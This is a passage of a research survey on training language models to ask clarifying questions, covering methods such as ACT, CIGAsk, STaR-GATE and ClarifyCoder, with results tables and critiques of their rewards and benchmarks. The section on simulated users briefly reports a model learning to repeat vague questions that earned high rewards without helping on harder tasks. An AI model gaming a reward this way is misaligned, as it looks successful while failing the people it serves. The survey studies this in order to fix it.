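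The combined model's questions were apparently worse too. Choosing at random between the model that always answers and the best model that always asks, with the odds set to give the same number of turns, would give an F1 of about 28. One possible reason is that the combined model's training pairs came from two other models, so they may not have contained the mistakes it was making.

### ACT: correcting the model's own replies

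*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) addresses that problem with an algorithm called Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT). ACT starts with conversations in which each assistant turn is labeled "clarify" or "answer". It builds a first set of pairs by keeping the dataset's reply as the better one and having Gemini Ultra write the worse one, which is a direct answer if the dataset's reply is a clarifying question, and vice versa.

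During training, ACT keeps replacing one half of each pair with something the current model has just produced:

1. The model being trained writes a reply to the conversation so far.
2. An action classifier, which is Gemini Ultra with ten worked examples, decides whether the reply asks or answers.
3. If the reply does the wrong one, it becomes the worse half of the pair.
4. If it does the right one, the conversation continues. A simulated user replies to any question, and the model carries on until it answers.
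5. ACT compares the final answer with the correct one. If they are close enough, the model's whole conversation becomes the better half of the pair. Otherwise it becomes the worse half.
6. A DPO step updates the model, and the next batch uses replies from the updated model.

In one of the test conversations, a user asks for a company's total liabilities and the table lists $909 for 2019 and $1,305 for 2018. The user means 2018. If this conversation were in the training data, the pair would depend on what the model did:

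| What the current model does | Better half | Worse half |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "$909" | The dataset's question | The model's answer |
| Asks which year, then answers "$1,305" | The model's conversation | Gemini's direct answer |
| Asks which year, then answers "$909" | The dataset's question | The model's conversation |

Pairs of the kind in the first row train the model to decide when to ask. Those in the third row can train it to ask a better question or to use the user's answer properly, because both halves of the pair begin with a clarifying question.

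### Database requests with a clear twin

Chen and colleagues tested ACT on PACIFIC (questions about financial tables and text), Abg-CoQA (questions about short passages), and a new dataset, AmbigSQL. AmbigSQL is based on Spider, a collection of plain-English requests paired with SQL database queries. Gemini Ultra rewrote each request to hide one of three things: what information the user wants, which records it concerns, or how to present the results. For example, it changed "Return the number of airports" to "How many are there?" Gemini also wrote the clarifying question that would recover the original request.

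Each ambiguous request therefore has a clear counterpart with the same database and correct query. The training set has 7,000 of each and the test set 1,034 of each. As a check, the researchers asked Gemini Ultra to write the queries. It got 31% right from the ambiguous requests alone and 77% right when also given the clarifying question and the user's reply, so the rewriting had usually removed information needed to write the query.

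The base model was Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral that had already been trained on UltraChat and UltraFeedback. In the table, "choice" is how well the model chose between asking and answering. For PACIFIC, this is the average of two F1 scores, and for AmbigSQL, it is accuracy. The answer scores for PACIFIC measure overlap with the correct answer, and the answer score for AmbigSQL is the share of final queries that returned the right results.

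| Conversations and method | PACIFIC choice | PACIFIC, all answers | PACIFIC, after a question | AmbigSQL choice | AmbigSQL, right query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, SFT | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 | 77.4 | 21.9 |
| 50, ACT | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 80.8 | 43.6 |
| 250, SFT | 86.9 | 63.3 | 56.7 | 99.8 | 51.0 |
| 250, ACT | 89.6 | 65.7 | 62.0 | 99.9 | 52.3 |
| 14,000, SFT | – | – | – | 99.8 | 63.1 |

ACT is most useful when data is scarce. With 50 conversations, it doubled the share of correct database queries, but with 250 its lead was about one point, and SFT on all the data did much better than either method did with 250. On PACIFIC, training on 50 conversations made the model much better at deciding when to ask and at using the reply, but its answers overall barely improved, presumably because most PACIFIC questions need no clarification.

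Models scored almost 100% on AmbigSQL at choosing between asking and answering, which should raise some doubt about what they had learned. SFT reached 97% with only 100 conversations, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with ten examples, got 72% to 79%. Rewrites like "How many are there?" lack a noun that the original questions contain, and a model could learn to check for the missing noun.

On Abg-CoQA, which was harder, an ordinary DPO baseline trained on 250 conversations chose correctly whether to ask 88.0% of the time, with an average F1 of 46.8. A model that never asked would score almost exactly the same if 88% of the questions were clear. ACT had a higher average F1, 53.3, but its accuracy was 86.2%, slightly lower than never asking would achieve.

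### Which part of ACT does the work

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm and retrained on the 50 PACIFIC conversations.

| Version | Choice | Answers after a question |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| ACT with random actions in the pairs | 63.2 | 32.8 |
| Fixed pairs, no sampling from the current model | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| Sampling, but no simulated conversations | 81.4 | 50.1 |
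| Full ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Training on pairs that contrast asking with answering improves the model's decisions about when to ask, even when the pairs are fixed, but its answers after a clarifying question are slightly worse than with SFT. Sampling replies from the current model improves both. Simulating the rest of the conversation barely improves the decisions about when to ask, because the labels already specify them, but it raises the score for the answers that follow by seven points.

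A toy calculation shows why sampling might help. Suppose the model gives the clarifying question a probability of 10%, its most likely guess 60% and all other replies 30%. One training step multiplies the weight of the better reply by 2.7 and divides the weight of the worse one by 2.7. If the worse reply is the most likely guess, the probability of asking rises to 34% and that of the guess falls to 28%. If the worse reply is one the model would write only once in a thousand times, the probability of asking rises to just 23%, and that of the guess stays at 51%. Gemini's direct answers may often be this unlikely for the smaller model because of their wording.

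The better reply in a pair can also be one the model is unlikely to write. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built pairs from a model's own conversations and the replies of an oracle that knew the correct answers. The oracle's replies were long and improbable for the model, and the researchers warn that training it directly to prefer them could make its writing less fluent. Instead, they filtered the pairs with two thresholds.

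Zephyr's earlier training on UltraFeedback did not hinder ACT, which scored 82.2 for its choices when it started from Zephyr and 75.7 when it started from plain Mistral 7B. Training on preferences that discourage questions apparently creates a habit that a few dozen conversations can change, and the rest of Zephyr's training helped.

### What the two methods assume

Zhang, Knox and Choi decide whether the model should ask by how many simulated users asking would satisfy, so they don't need labels for when to ask. They do need a full set of expected answers, because no simulated user will have an interpretation that the annotators missed. ACT has one user per conversation and takes the decision from a human or synthetic label. If that label is wrong, ACT will penalize the model for behaving correctly, however well the conversation would have gone. Chen and colleagues call this reliance on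 labels and reference answers their biggest limitation.

Both methods also assume that users know what they want and can say so, but their simulated users differ in how much they know. In Zhang, Knox and Choi's method, the simulated user sees the expected answer. In ACT's question-answering tasks, Gemini first summarizes what the user wants to find out, such as "the change in revenue between 2018 and 2019", and the simulated user replies from that summary. The summary is closer to what a real person knows and leaves less room for hints. For AmbigSQL, the simulated user sees the correct query, which most people who need help with a database could not write.

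ACT generates new replies during training, which takes a lot of computation. Training on 250 PACIFIC conversations took about 16 hours on eight large GPUs, and Gemini had to classify replies and simulate users throughout. Zhang, Knox and Choi sample their candidate replies only once, before DPO begins, so the pairs gradually become less like what the model would write.

It is unclear how much this matters outside ACT. Wu and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B model with DPO on a fixed set of pairs, then continued with pairs drawn from the model as it changed. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 12.3% to 13.0%, and the share of mathematics problems solved rose from 15.5% to 16.5%. These gains are small, and some may come from the additional training.

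Training on pairs can also do harm if the simulated conversations are poor. In *TO-GATE* (2025), which trains models to draw out people's preferences, ordinary DPO on simulated dialogues tended to do worse than SFT on good dialogues alone, which the paper attributes to noise in the simulated conversations. SFT can leave out doubtful dialogues, but DPO needs a worse example for each pair, and that example may be a good question that drew an unhelpful simulated reply.

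### Looking further ahead

Zhang, Knox and Choi simulate only one question and one reply, while later methods simulate more of the conversation. For each candidate reply, Wu and colleagues have GPT-4o mini play the user for a few more turns. They score each whole conversation on the quality of the final product and on how engaging it was, minus a penalty for length. The candidate with the highest average score becomes the preferred reply in the pair.

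They trained this model on programming conversations and then tested it on Abg-CoQA without further training.

| Model | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| *CollabLLM* | 53% | 28% |

Wu and colleagues present this as evidence that the collaborative habit generalizes. The model learned to ask more, but it asked nearly three times as many unnecessary clarifying questions as before. The reported scores imply that about 12% of the test questions are ambiguous, so roughly four out of five of the model's clarifying questions were unnecessary. Its average F1 was 55.1, compared with 53.3 for the untrained Llama and 56.6 for GPT-4o.

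Real users were happier with the trained model than this suggests. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, those with the trained model finished 10% sooner and rated their documents more highly than those with the untrained one. Some complained that it asked for information they had already given. An assistant has much more to ask about when helping with a personal statement than when answering a question on a passage, so needless questions may have been rarer in this study.

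*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to every turn of a conversation, using a look-ahead preference tree. The model writes several replies, a simulated user and the model continue each one for up to five steps, and a judge scores the results. The best and worst replies form a pair if their scores differ by at least 0.1. The conversation continues from the best reply and the process repeats, so a single conversation yields many pairs. After DPO, the improved model builds the next set of trees.

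Baruch and colleagues tested look-ahead only on simulated counseling for smoking and obesity, and did not measure clarification. GPT-3.5 simulated the patients and judged the sessions. The best model trained with five steps of look-ahead scored 3.98, compared with 3.78 for the best trained without it and 3.45 for the untrained model. The difference between the two trained models could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). It is still unclear whether looking further ahead would help a model decide when to ask for clarification.

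Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, report clarification results for a related method, DialogGRPO. They take real requests to a commercial assistant, remove known details and have a strong model propose several questions at each point in the conversation. They merge paths that have recovered the same details, which turns the tree of possible conversations into a more compact graph. They score each question on the details it recovers immediately and on how well the conversations that follow it turn out. Because they build the whole graph before training, they don't need to run a simulated user during training.

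The trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen model asked for clarification on more than 88% of the vague requests, without asking too often on complete ones. On real requests that lacked critical information, seven untrained models asked less than 11% of the time.

DialogGRPO compares whole groups of questions and penalizes the worse ones less than DPO does. It trains the model to imitate every question in the group, with a weight of exp(*A*/β), where *A* is how far the question's score lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. With β at 1, a question one standard deviation above average gets a weight of 2.72, and one the same distance below gets 0.37. Every weight is positive, so a poor question becomes less likely only because the model imitates the better ones more strongly.

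## Rewards for when to ask and what to ask

SFT and DPO both train on replies that someone has already marked as good. Reinforcement learning needs only a score, so nobody has to write the ideal question in advance. The model tries several questions, a simulated user answers each one, and training makes each question more or less likely depending on what the answer lets the model do.

### STaR-GATE keeps the conversations that worked

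Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, used everyday requests whose best answer depends on who is asking, such as how to prepare for a job interview. GPT-4 invented the users, among them Zara, an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes. It then wrote an ideal answer for each user with the profile in view. Training goes in rounds:

1. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which can't see the profile, holds ten conversations about the request, with up to three questions in each. A larger model plays Zara.
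2. The original Mistral model calculates how probable the ideal answer is after each conversation.
3. The method keeps the conversation that makes the ideal answer most probable.
4. SFT trains the model on the questions in that conversation, and on an answer that the model itself writes at the end.

After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of test tasks. Without the self-written answers from step 4, the model lost the ability to answer and responded to Zara's replies with more questions. When Andukuri and colleagues used GPT-4's ideal answers instead, the model learned to make up personal details, such as a pet python called Nimbus, because those answers relied on a profile the model wasn't given.

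Much of the 72% win rate seems to come from better use of the user's replies. When the original model wrote all the final answers, the trained model's conversations led to the better answer only 57% of the time after two rounds and 50% after three. The win rate was also lower when other models played the user, peaking at 65% and 62%.

STaR-GATE can't teach a model when to ask, because its prompt forbids answering until the questions are over. It also scores each conversation as a whole, so the model learns to imitate a pointless second question along with a good first one.

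### CIGAsk scores each reply separately

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tackles both problems with a method called CIGAsk. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same request. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

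CIGAsk makes five attempts per request, with GPT-4o as a simulated user who knows the intended question. The final answer earns between 0 and 1 for its overlap with the correct one. Each question also earns a Counterfactual Information Gain (CIG):

$$\text{IG}_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_{\le t}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_{\le t} \setminus u_t)$$

Here *y*\* is the correct answer, *h* is the conversation up to and including the user's reply *u*, and the second term uses the same conversation with that reply blanked out. A frozen model computes both probabilities. The question stays in both versions, so any hint in its wording affects both probabilities.

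The third reward is a bonus that depends on whether the dataset labels the request ambiguous. On a request labeled ambiguous, the model gets +0.3 for asking and −0.3 for not asking. On a clear request, it gets −0.3 for asking and 0 for answering directly.

### A vague question and a useful one

In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, and the answer is 73,260. A prompted model asked for more context, got no new information and answered 131,028. The model trained with CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and answered correctly. The probabilities and the third attempt below are invented.

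| Attempt | Probability of 73,260 without the reply | With the reply | CIG | Answer score plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you provide more context?", then 131,028 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0 + 0.3 |
| "Which period are you asking about?", then 73,260 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1 + 0.3 |
| 131,028 straight away | – | – | – | 0 − 0.3 |

Suppose these three attempts are the whole group. Using the last column alone, the vague question has an advantage of −0.20 and the immediate guess −1.11, so training would discourage the vague question only slightly. CIGAsk standardizes the CIG scores separately, which gives +1 for the useful question and −1 for the vague one, and adds these to the advantages. The vague question's advantage drops to −1.20, so training discourages it about as much as the immediate guess.

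If the group contains only one question, however, that question's CIG equals the group average, so its CIG advantage is zero. CIG can therefore rank questions against each other, but the bonus is needed to get a model that seldom asks to ask more often.

### Results on financial tables

The main test was PACIFIC, the set of questions about financial reports that Chen and colleagues had used to test ACT. It has 15,087 training examples and 1,952 test examples, 16% of them ambiguous. The table gives percentages, and the answer scores measure word overlap with the correct answer.

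| Qwen2.5 model | All answers | Answers after a question | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, told to answer | 31.2 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 7B, told to ask first | 17.7 | 17.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 7B, prompted to choose | 48.1 | 41.8 | 32.9 | 41.0 |
| 7B, SFT only | 58.1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3B, CIGAsk | 67.3 | 63.3 | 53.9 | 17.9 |
| 7B, CIGAsk | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.3 | 26.0 |

CIGAsk clearly improves the answers, but the larger model still asks for clarification too often. It does so on 26% of the clear questions in PACIFIC, and because most PACIFIC questions are clear, roughly three in five of its requests for clarification are unnecessary. The same recipe did much better on Gemma 2 9B, which asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous questions and only 3% of clear ones. How much a model over-asks after this training seems to depend heavily on the starting model.

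The SFT row is a poor guide to what SFT can do. The model in that row is CIGAsk's starting point. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 1,300 clarification conversations, but it never asked a question in the test. Chen and colleagues used SFT on 250 conversations to get a model to ask questions on PACIFIC.

### What each reward contributes

Li and colleagues retrained the 7B model without each reward in turn.

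| Rewards besides the answer score | All answers | Answers after a question | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIG and bonus | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.3 | 26.0 |
| CIG only | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17.1 | 3.6 |
| Bonus only | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
| Neither | 68.3 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 3.5 |

The bonus gets the model to ask for clarification. Without it, the model asks about fewer than one in five ambiguous questions, and its clarifying questions fail about twice as often. Sometimes it writes the user's reply or just restates the request. CIG raises answer scores by about five points with or without the bonus.

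The five-point difference is less certain than it looks, because every result comes from a single training run. With a bonus of 0.1 the overall answer score was 70.2, lower than with no bonus, and with 0.5 it was 70.3. There is no obvious reason why a small bonus should lower the score and a medium one raise it, so scores may well vary by several points between runs by chance. The increase in asking from 17% to 87% is far too large to be explained by such variation.

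In another run, the model being trained calculated the CIG scores instead of the frozen copy. The answer score fell to 60.7, well below the 74.4 without any CIG. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward drifting as the model changes. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used the current model to score a similar reward in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* and saw steady improvement, so freezing the scorer may matter only in some set-ups.

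### Other datasets and ordinary questions

Li and colleagues also say that their recipe works when they retrain a model on another dataset with the same settings, which they call transfer. On Abg-CoQA, the 7B model's answer score was 72.4, compared with 63.8 for SFT. On AmbigNQ, the Google queries behind AmbigQA, exact matches rose from 10.9% to 51.1%. Hints in the simulated user's replies may account for part of that rise, as in Zhang, Knox and Choi's experiments.

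Training didn't damage ordinary question answering. When told to answer directly, the PACIFIC model scored 56.2 on TriviaQA and 25.9 on NQ-Open, slightly above the untrained model's 54.0 and 25.1. When free to ask, it did so on 5.6% of TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of NQ-Open questions. Li and colleagues interpret these low rates as restraint, but on NQ-Open the model could equally be asking too rarely, since AmbigQA's annotators judged more than half of one sample of the same kind of Google queries to be ambiguous.

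### SpeakRL and CLAIM reward something else

CIG depends on what the user's reply adds, whereas *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewards the question itself. Claude Sonnet 4 reads the conversation and the question, but no reply, and gives 1 if the question is relevant, clear and specific, and 0 otherwise. A second reward depends on whether the model puts its reasoning and its question between the right markers.

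Both rewards favor asking. A model that answers a clear request directly gets 0 from the judge and at most partial credit for format. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that nothing penalizes needless questions. Their 25,000 training dialogues are about bookings and contain deliberate ambiguities, so asking is often appropriate. The same rewards could do harm on an ordinary mix of requests.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 46.2% of simulated booking tasks after this training, up from 25.6% before, and its conversations became shorter. DPO on similar data reached 45.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Claude both wrote the training data and played the user in the test, so the model may have learned to ask questions that work well with Claude.

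Deng and colleagues compared two rewards, a judge's rating of question quality and information gain, on simulated customer-service tasks. On retail tasks, the models trained with each reward both completed 18.3%. On airline tasks, which neither model had trained on, the model trained with the judge completed 8.0% and the one trained with information gain completed 17.3%, compared with 14.3% without clarification. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the gap between the two models is fewer than five tasks per run.

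*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) measures how much a reply to a clarifying question helps only while building the training data. Five language models answer a request, and software groups the answers by meaning. If the answers split into groups of two, two and one, their entropy is 1.05. DeepSeek-V3 then writes three clarifying questions, each with an imagined reply, and the five models answer the request again with each reply. A reply that brings all five answers into agreement lowers the entropy by 1.05, and one that leaves one answer different from the other four lowers it by 0.55. The question whose reply lowers the entropy most becomes the training target.

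After SFT on about 10,000 such examples, GRPO rewards the model for matching the target decision and for a plausible, well-formed output. When Yang and colleagues left out the entropy step, the share of questions about the right missing detail fell from 55% to 43% on one of three test sets. GRPO raised the accuracy of the decision to ask by two to three percentage points on each set. On IN3, though, the final accuracy of 87% is still just below what always asking would score, and the share of questions about the right detail fell from 72% to 63%.

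This approach needs no correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the answer the five models agree on is right. DeepSeek-V3 also writes the question and an imagined reply together, and an overly helpful reply can make a mediocre question look good.

### When the simulated user volunteers too much

Deng and colleagues saw this happen in training. Their simulated customers were cooperative and revealed the next part of the hidden goal when asked, "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The model soon learned to repeat vague questions like that one, which earned high rewards but failed on harder tasks.

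Their solution was a stricter simulated user, who answers such questions with "No, that's all" and gives details only when the model asks for them specifically. With this user, asking a customer to confirm a sneaker exchange she had already requested scored −0.05, and asking how she wanted to pay scored 0.65. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) also trains with a strict user. CIGAsk's user must keep replies under 20 words, give one piece of information at a time and never mention a number from the answer.

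Real people are less consistent than strict simulated users. Many would answer "Anything else?" with exactly the detail the model needs, but training with a strict simulated user doesn't reward the model for asking that. Others hold back even when asked directly. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulated users to copy 13 such habits, including shifting goals and refusing to clarify. Some evidence suggests that what a model learns from strict simulated users carries over to people. Pranav M R and colleagues reward a model for the share of deleted details it recovers from a simulated user told never to volunteer anything. In their study with 76 people, the trained model helped users match a reference image more closely with fewer questions.

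A simulated user can also give wrong information. When a 3-billion-parameter model replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user in CIGAsk's training, the answer score fell from 79.5 to 67.7. Li and colleagues checked eight of the small model's replies by hand, and only one matched the user's intention. When asked which expense it meant, the model answered research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. After a wrong reply like this, a good question earns little or even loses points. A 7-billion-parameter simulator got all eight replies right and did almost as well as GPT-4o.

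### When the frozen model already knew the answer

CIG is small if the frozen model already gives the right answer a high probability. Suppose it gives the 2019 figure a probability of 0.95 because people usually want the latest year. If the user means 2019, even a perfect question can raise the log-probability by only 0.05. If the user means 2018, the same question might raise the probability from 0.05 to 0.90, a log-probability gain of 2.9, which CIGAsk caps at 2. The request doesn't show which year the user means, so the question is equally sensible in both cases.

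This would be reasonable if the scores were averaged over many users, since a question that rarely changes anything is worth little. But each training example has one intended meaning, and CIGAsk standardizes the scores within each group. If two questions score 0.01 and 0.04, their advantages are still −1 and +1, so a tiny difference affects training as much as a large one, even when the reply hardly mattered.

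*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the model according to how much a reply changes the probability of its next action, which avoids the need for a known answer. A misleading reply can also change this probability, so the method adds a reward for completing the task.

### When the label is wrong

CIGAsk's bonus depends on the accuracy of the dataset's labels. For a request labeled ambiguous, asking earns 0.6 more than not asking, and for one labeled clear, it earns 0.3 less. If the model can't tell a group of requests apart, the bonus alone favors asking when more than a third of them are labeled ambiguous, although GRPO's standardization makes this threshold approximate. A clear request mislabeled as ambiguous also teaches the model to ask even when it would have answered correctly without asking, since a right answer scores 1.3 after a question and 0.7 without one.

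CLAIM replaces human labels with two automatic signals, disagreement among the five models and another model's judgment of whether the request is complete. The signals conflicted on 52% of the training requests, about as often as two random signals would, and a further model decided those cases. Using both signals still gave better results than using either alone, but GRPO then rewards the model for reproducing labels even though the two signals conflicted on about half of them.

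A reward that penalizes questions doesn't require ambiguity labels. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) rewards accuracy and subtracts a fixed penalty for each question. On PACIFIC with Gemma 2 9B, this method's answer score was 72.6 without ambiguity labels and 78.7 with them, and CIGAsk's was 77.4. The figures come from different test procedures, but they suggest that labels help when they are available.

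## Code models that ask about missing requirements

Programming suits research on clarification because researchers can run the final program against tests to see whether asking led to the right result. They can also define an unclear request by the programs that would satisfy it. HumanEval, a standard set of 164 Python problems, includes one that says to add 1 to each number in a list. For *HumanEvalComm* (2024), researchers edited HumanEval's problems by hand to make them ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent. The table shows how each kind of edit could change what a correct program does.

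| Kind of problem | Text | What a correct program could do |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | "Return list with elements incremented by 1" | Add 1 |
| Ambiguous | "Return list with elements incremented by a number" | Add 1, add 2, or add a number that the caller supplies |
| Incomplete | "Return list with elements incremented" | Add any amount, though most programmers would add 1 |
| Inconsistent | "Return list with elements incremented by 1", with an example that turns [1, 2, 3] into [3, 4, 5] | Nothing, because no program fits both the sentence and the example |

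Suppose two programs count as the same when they give the same output for every valid input. Then a clear problem allows one program, an ambiguous or incomplete problem allows at least two, and an inconsistent problem allows none. This classification doesn't account for convention. Taken literally, the incomplete version in the table allows many programs, but asking about it would probably waste the user's time.

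Models mostly guessed on the edited problems. More than 60% of their responses were still code, and the share of problems they solved on the first try typically fell by 35% to 52%. Prompting changed how often a model asked questions more than it changed the quality of its questions. An agent built on ChatGPT 3.5 raised the share of problems where the model asked a question by 59 percentage points, but raised the rate of good questions by only 5 points.

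### ClarifyCoder's training data

*Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* uses a method called ClarifyCoder to train a model to ask clarifying questions. Gemini rewrote 10,000 problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises, to make them ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent. It also wrote the clarifying questions, with access to the original problems. The researchers mixed the resulting 29,896 examples with ordinary coding data so that the model would keep writing code.

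Three versions of each problem would make 30,000 examples, so hardly any were discarded, and a quality check can't have removed many bad rewrites. If 14% of the rewrites were still solvable, as in *LHAW*'s trials with deleted details, about 4,200 examples would teach the model to ask when it didn't need to.

Showing Gemini the original helps it ask about the right detail, but its question may then mention something that only the original contains. A model trained on such questions could learn to make up details. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) built similar data from bug reports and filtered out questions that mentioned details missing from the shortened report.

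### More questions but fewer correct programs

The researchers tested ClarifyCoder on HumanEvalComm V2, a revised version of the benchmark. They trained one model to predict the whole text of each example and another to predict only the answer, as is usual in SFT.

| Model | Asks on unclear problems | Correct programs after clarification |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 42.0% |
| ClarifyCoder, loss on the whole text | 57.4% | 35.3% |
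| ClarifyCoder, loss on answers only | 63.6% | 29.4% |

The model that asked most often wrote the fewest correct programs. Its accuracy on the original, clear HumanEval problems stayed near 73%, so it could still code. Training also seems to have caused little over-asking on those problems, because replies without a program would presumably have failed the tests and lowered that accuracy.

The model that asked on 63.6% of problems solved only 29.4% of the whole test. If every reply had restored the missing detail and the model had then coded as well as it does on clear problems, it would have solved 73% of the problems it asked about, or about 46% of the test, even if it had failed all the others. So either many of its questions didn't recover the missing detail, or it often failed to use the reply, a common weakness in other kinds of task too. The training data may be part of the cause.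 It teaches the model to respond to an unclear problem with a question and to a clear problem with a program, but apparently not to write a program after getting a reply.

The untrained model's guesses were also surprisingly good. It asked on only 24.1% of the problems, so it solved at least 18% of them without asking. HumanEval is old and widely copied, and a model that has seen the original problem may fill in the missing requirement from memory. Guessing would then work better on HumanEvalComm than on new problems.

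After training, the model asked on 76% of incomplete problems, 63% of ambiguous ones and 49% of inconsistent ones. Inconsistent problems may be hardest because the model can write a sensible program from the sentence alone, and can detect the conflict only by working through the example as well.

The benchmark probably makes these rates look better than they are. The researchers made V2 by editing problems that had not prompted questions. Some of these problems were probably still clear enough to solve, and fixing them makes the test fairer. But the edits may also have removed problems with gaps that models tend to overlook, which would raise the share of problems that prompt a question. Every problem in the edited set is supposed to need clarification, so only the original HumanEval problems test for over-asking, and they weren't chosen to look unclear.

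A language model judged the quality of the questions, so the scores depend on how well it can tell useful questions from merely plausible ones. The researchers also checked their synthetic data using perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict, but they compared the rewritten problems with the answers. Comparing the rewritten problems with the originals would have been more useful, because it could have shown whether the rewriting made the text noticeably odd.

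### Asking when sampled programs disagree

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, had earlier found a way to ask selectively without training. Their method estimates whether a request allows more than one program by having the model write several and running them:

1. The model writes some difficult test inputs. Software then makes many more with small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
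2. The model writes several programs for the request, and the method runs them all on these inputs.
3. If every program gives the same outputs, the user receives one of them.
4. Otherwise, the method groups the programs by their outputs and shows the model one from each group. The model works out why they differ and writes clarifying questions.
5. The method adds the questions and the user's replies to the request, and the model writes the final program.

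Running the programs keeps differences in wording from counting as disagreement, as they can when researchers compare sampled answers in plain English. The model can also ask specific questions, because it sees two or more programs that do different things.

On MBPP-sanitized, a set of 427 short Python problems, the method flagged 140 as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered the questions. GPT-4 solved 71.0% of the 427 problems by default and 80.8% with these answers. GPT-Engineer, a tool that asks about every request, reached 73.8%. The gain of 9.8 points is about 42 problems, equivalent to 30% of the flagged problems.

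The people who answered the questions could see the unit tests, with examples of the expected output. The simulated user in a larger experiment could too, and there GPT-4's average over four benchmarks rose from 68.0% to 75.8%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information about the tests that a real user would not have thought to give. Real users often can't list the right outputs for awkward inputs until they have seen a program fail.

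Disagreement between programs, like disagreement between answers, is an imperfect sign of ambiguity, since a bug can make programs differ and a strong default can make them agree. Mu and colleagues introduce their method with the request "Write a function to sort a list of elements", which doesn't specify ascending or descending order. If a model always sorts in ascending order, the check would classify this request as clear. That may be fine for sorting, since people usually want ascending order, but the check would also miss ambiguity when the model's default is bad. It would also miss a conflict between a problem's sentence and its example if the model always followed the sentence. Nobody labeled the 427 problems as clear or ambiguous, so the experiment can't show how often these errors happened.

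Newer agents still benefit from asking only about choices that affect the program. *CONTRA* (2026) looks for questions whose answers would change how the code behaves, and uses each reply to decide whether to stop or what to ask next. On ClarifyCodeBench, it had the highest F1 of the methods compared, with agents built on four models that included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also beat the coding tools Claude Code and OpenHands when all three used the same model. So a coding agent can ask better questions without fine-tuning, though a comparison with a model trained to ask would be more informative.

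### Finding gaps in descriptions that people wrote

ClarifyCoder's unclear problems come from a language model. In *Python Code Generation by Asking Clarification Questions*, Li, Mesgar and colleagues (2022) instead started with descriptions that people had written beside their own code in data-science notebooks, and looked for steps in the code that the descriptions left out. Their dataset, CodeClarQA, has 19,368 pairs of descriptions and code, 64% of which have at least one clarifying question.

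Software first extracts the main operations from each program, such as fitting a model or saving it to a file. It then compares the official documentation of each operation with the description. If no part of the documentation is similar enough to any part of the description, the software labels the operation missing and fills in a question template, such as "Do you want to call anything related to fit? If yes, which one?" Based on error rates in a sample that two PhD students annotated, about 93% of the operations labeled missing were actually missing.

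But a description can omit an operation without making the request ambiguous. Someone who wants to save a trained model may not care which function saves it. The notes in a notebook also explain finished code to a reader, so they leave out details that someone requesting the code might have included.

The questions also give away too much. Every answer in the dataset is positive, so a question about a specific function reveals that the correct program uses it. Li and colleagues found that code generators matched the reference programs more closely when given the questions and answers, but some of that gain must come from being told which functions to use. The researchers also measured similarity to the reference code without running the programs.

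They also trained classifiers to predict from the description alone whether it needed clarification. The best was right 71.5% of the time and had an F1 of 78.1. A system that always asked would be right 63% of the time, because 63% of the descriptions in this test set have questions, and would have an F1 of 77.3. The classifier learned something, since its accuracy was higher than that, but its F1 was barely higher and greatly overstates how well it did.

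### Curiosity by Design

Darji and Lutellier (2025), in *Curiosity by Design*, also separate deciding whether to ask from writing the question, but they train both parts on synthetic data. GPT-4o-mini wrote 4,161 coding requests with clarity ratings to train a small classifier, and 9,969 pairs of vague requests and clarifying questions to train Gemma 3 1B. After the user replies, the classifier uses the whole conversation to predict whether another question is necessary.

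Many of the vague requests contain only code, so the user could want a review, a bug fix or a new feature. In one example, a developer pastes in a function with a comment that it should fetch user data. The untuned Gemma explains what the function is for, while the tuned version asks which data to return and what to do if the request to the server fails.

Students with two to four years of coding experience compared the tuned model's questions with the untuned model's. They preferred the tuned model's questions for precision and focus in 68% of cases, but for fit to the programming task in only 45%. In a second study, they preferred the full system's final answers for precision and focus in 82% of cases and for correctness in 66%.

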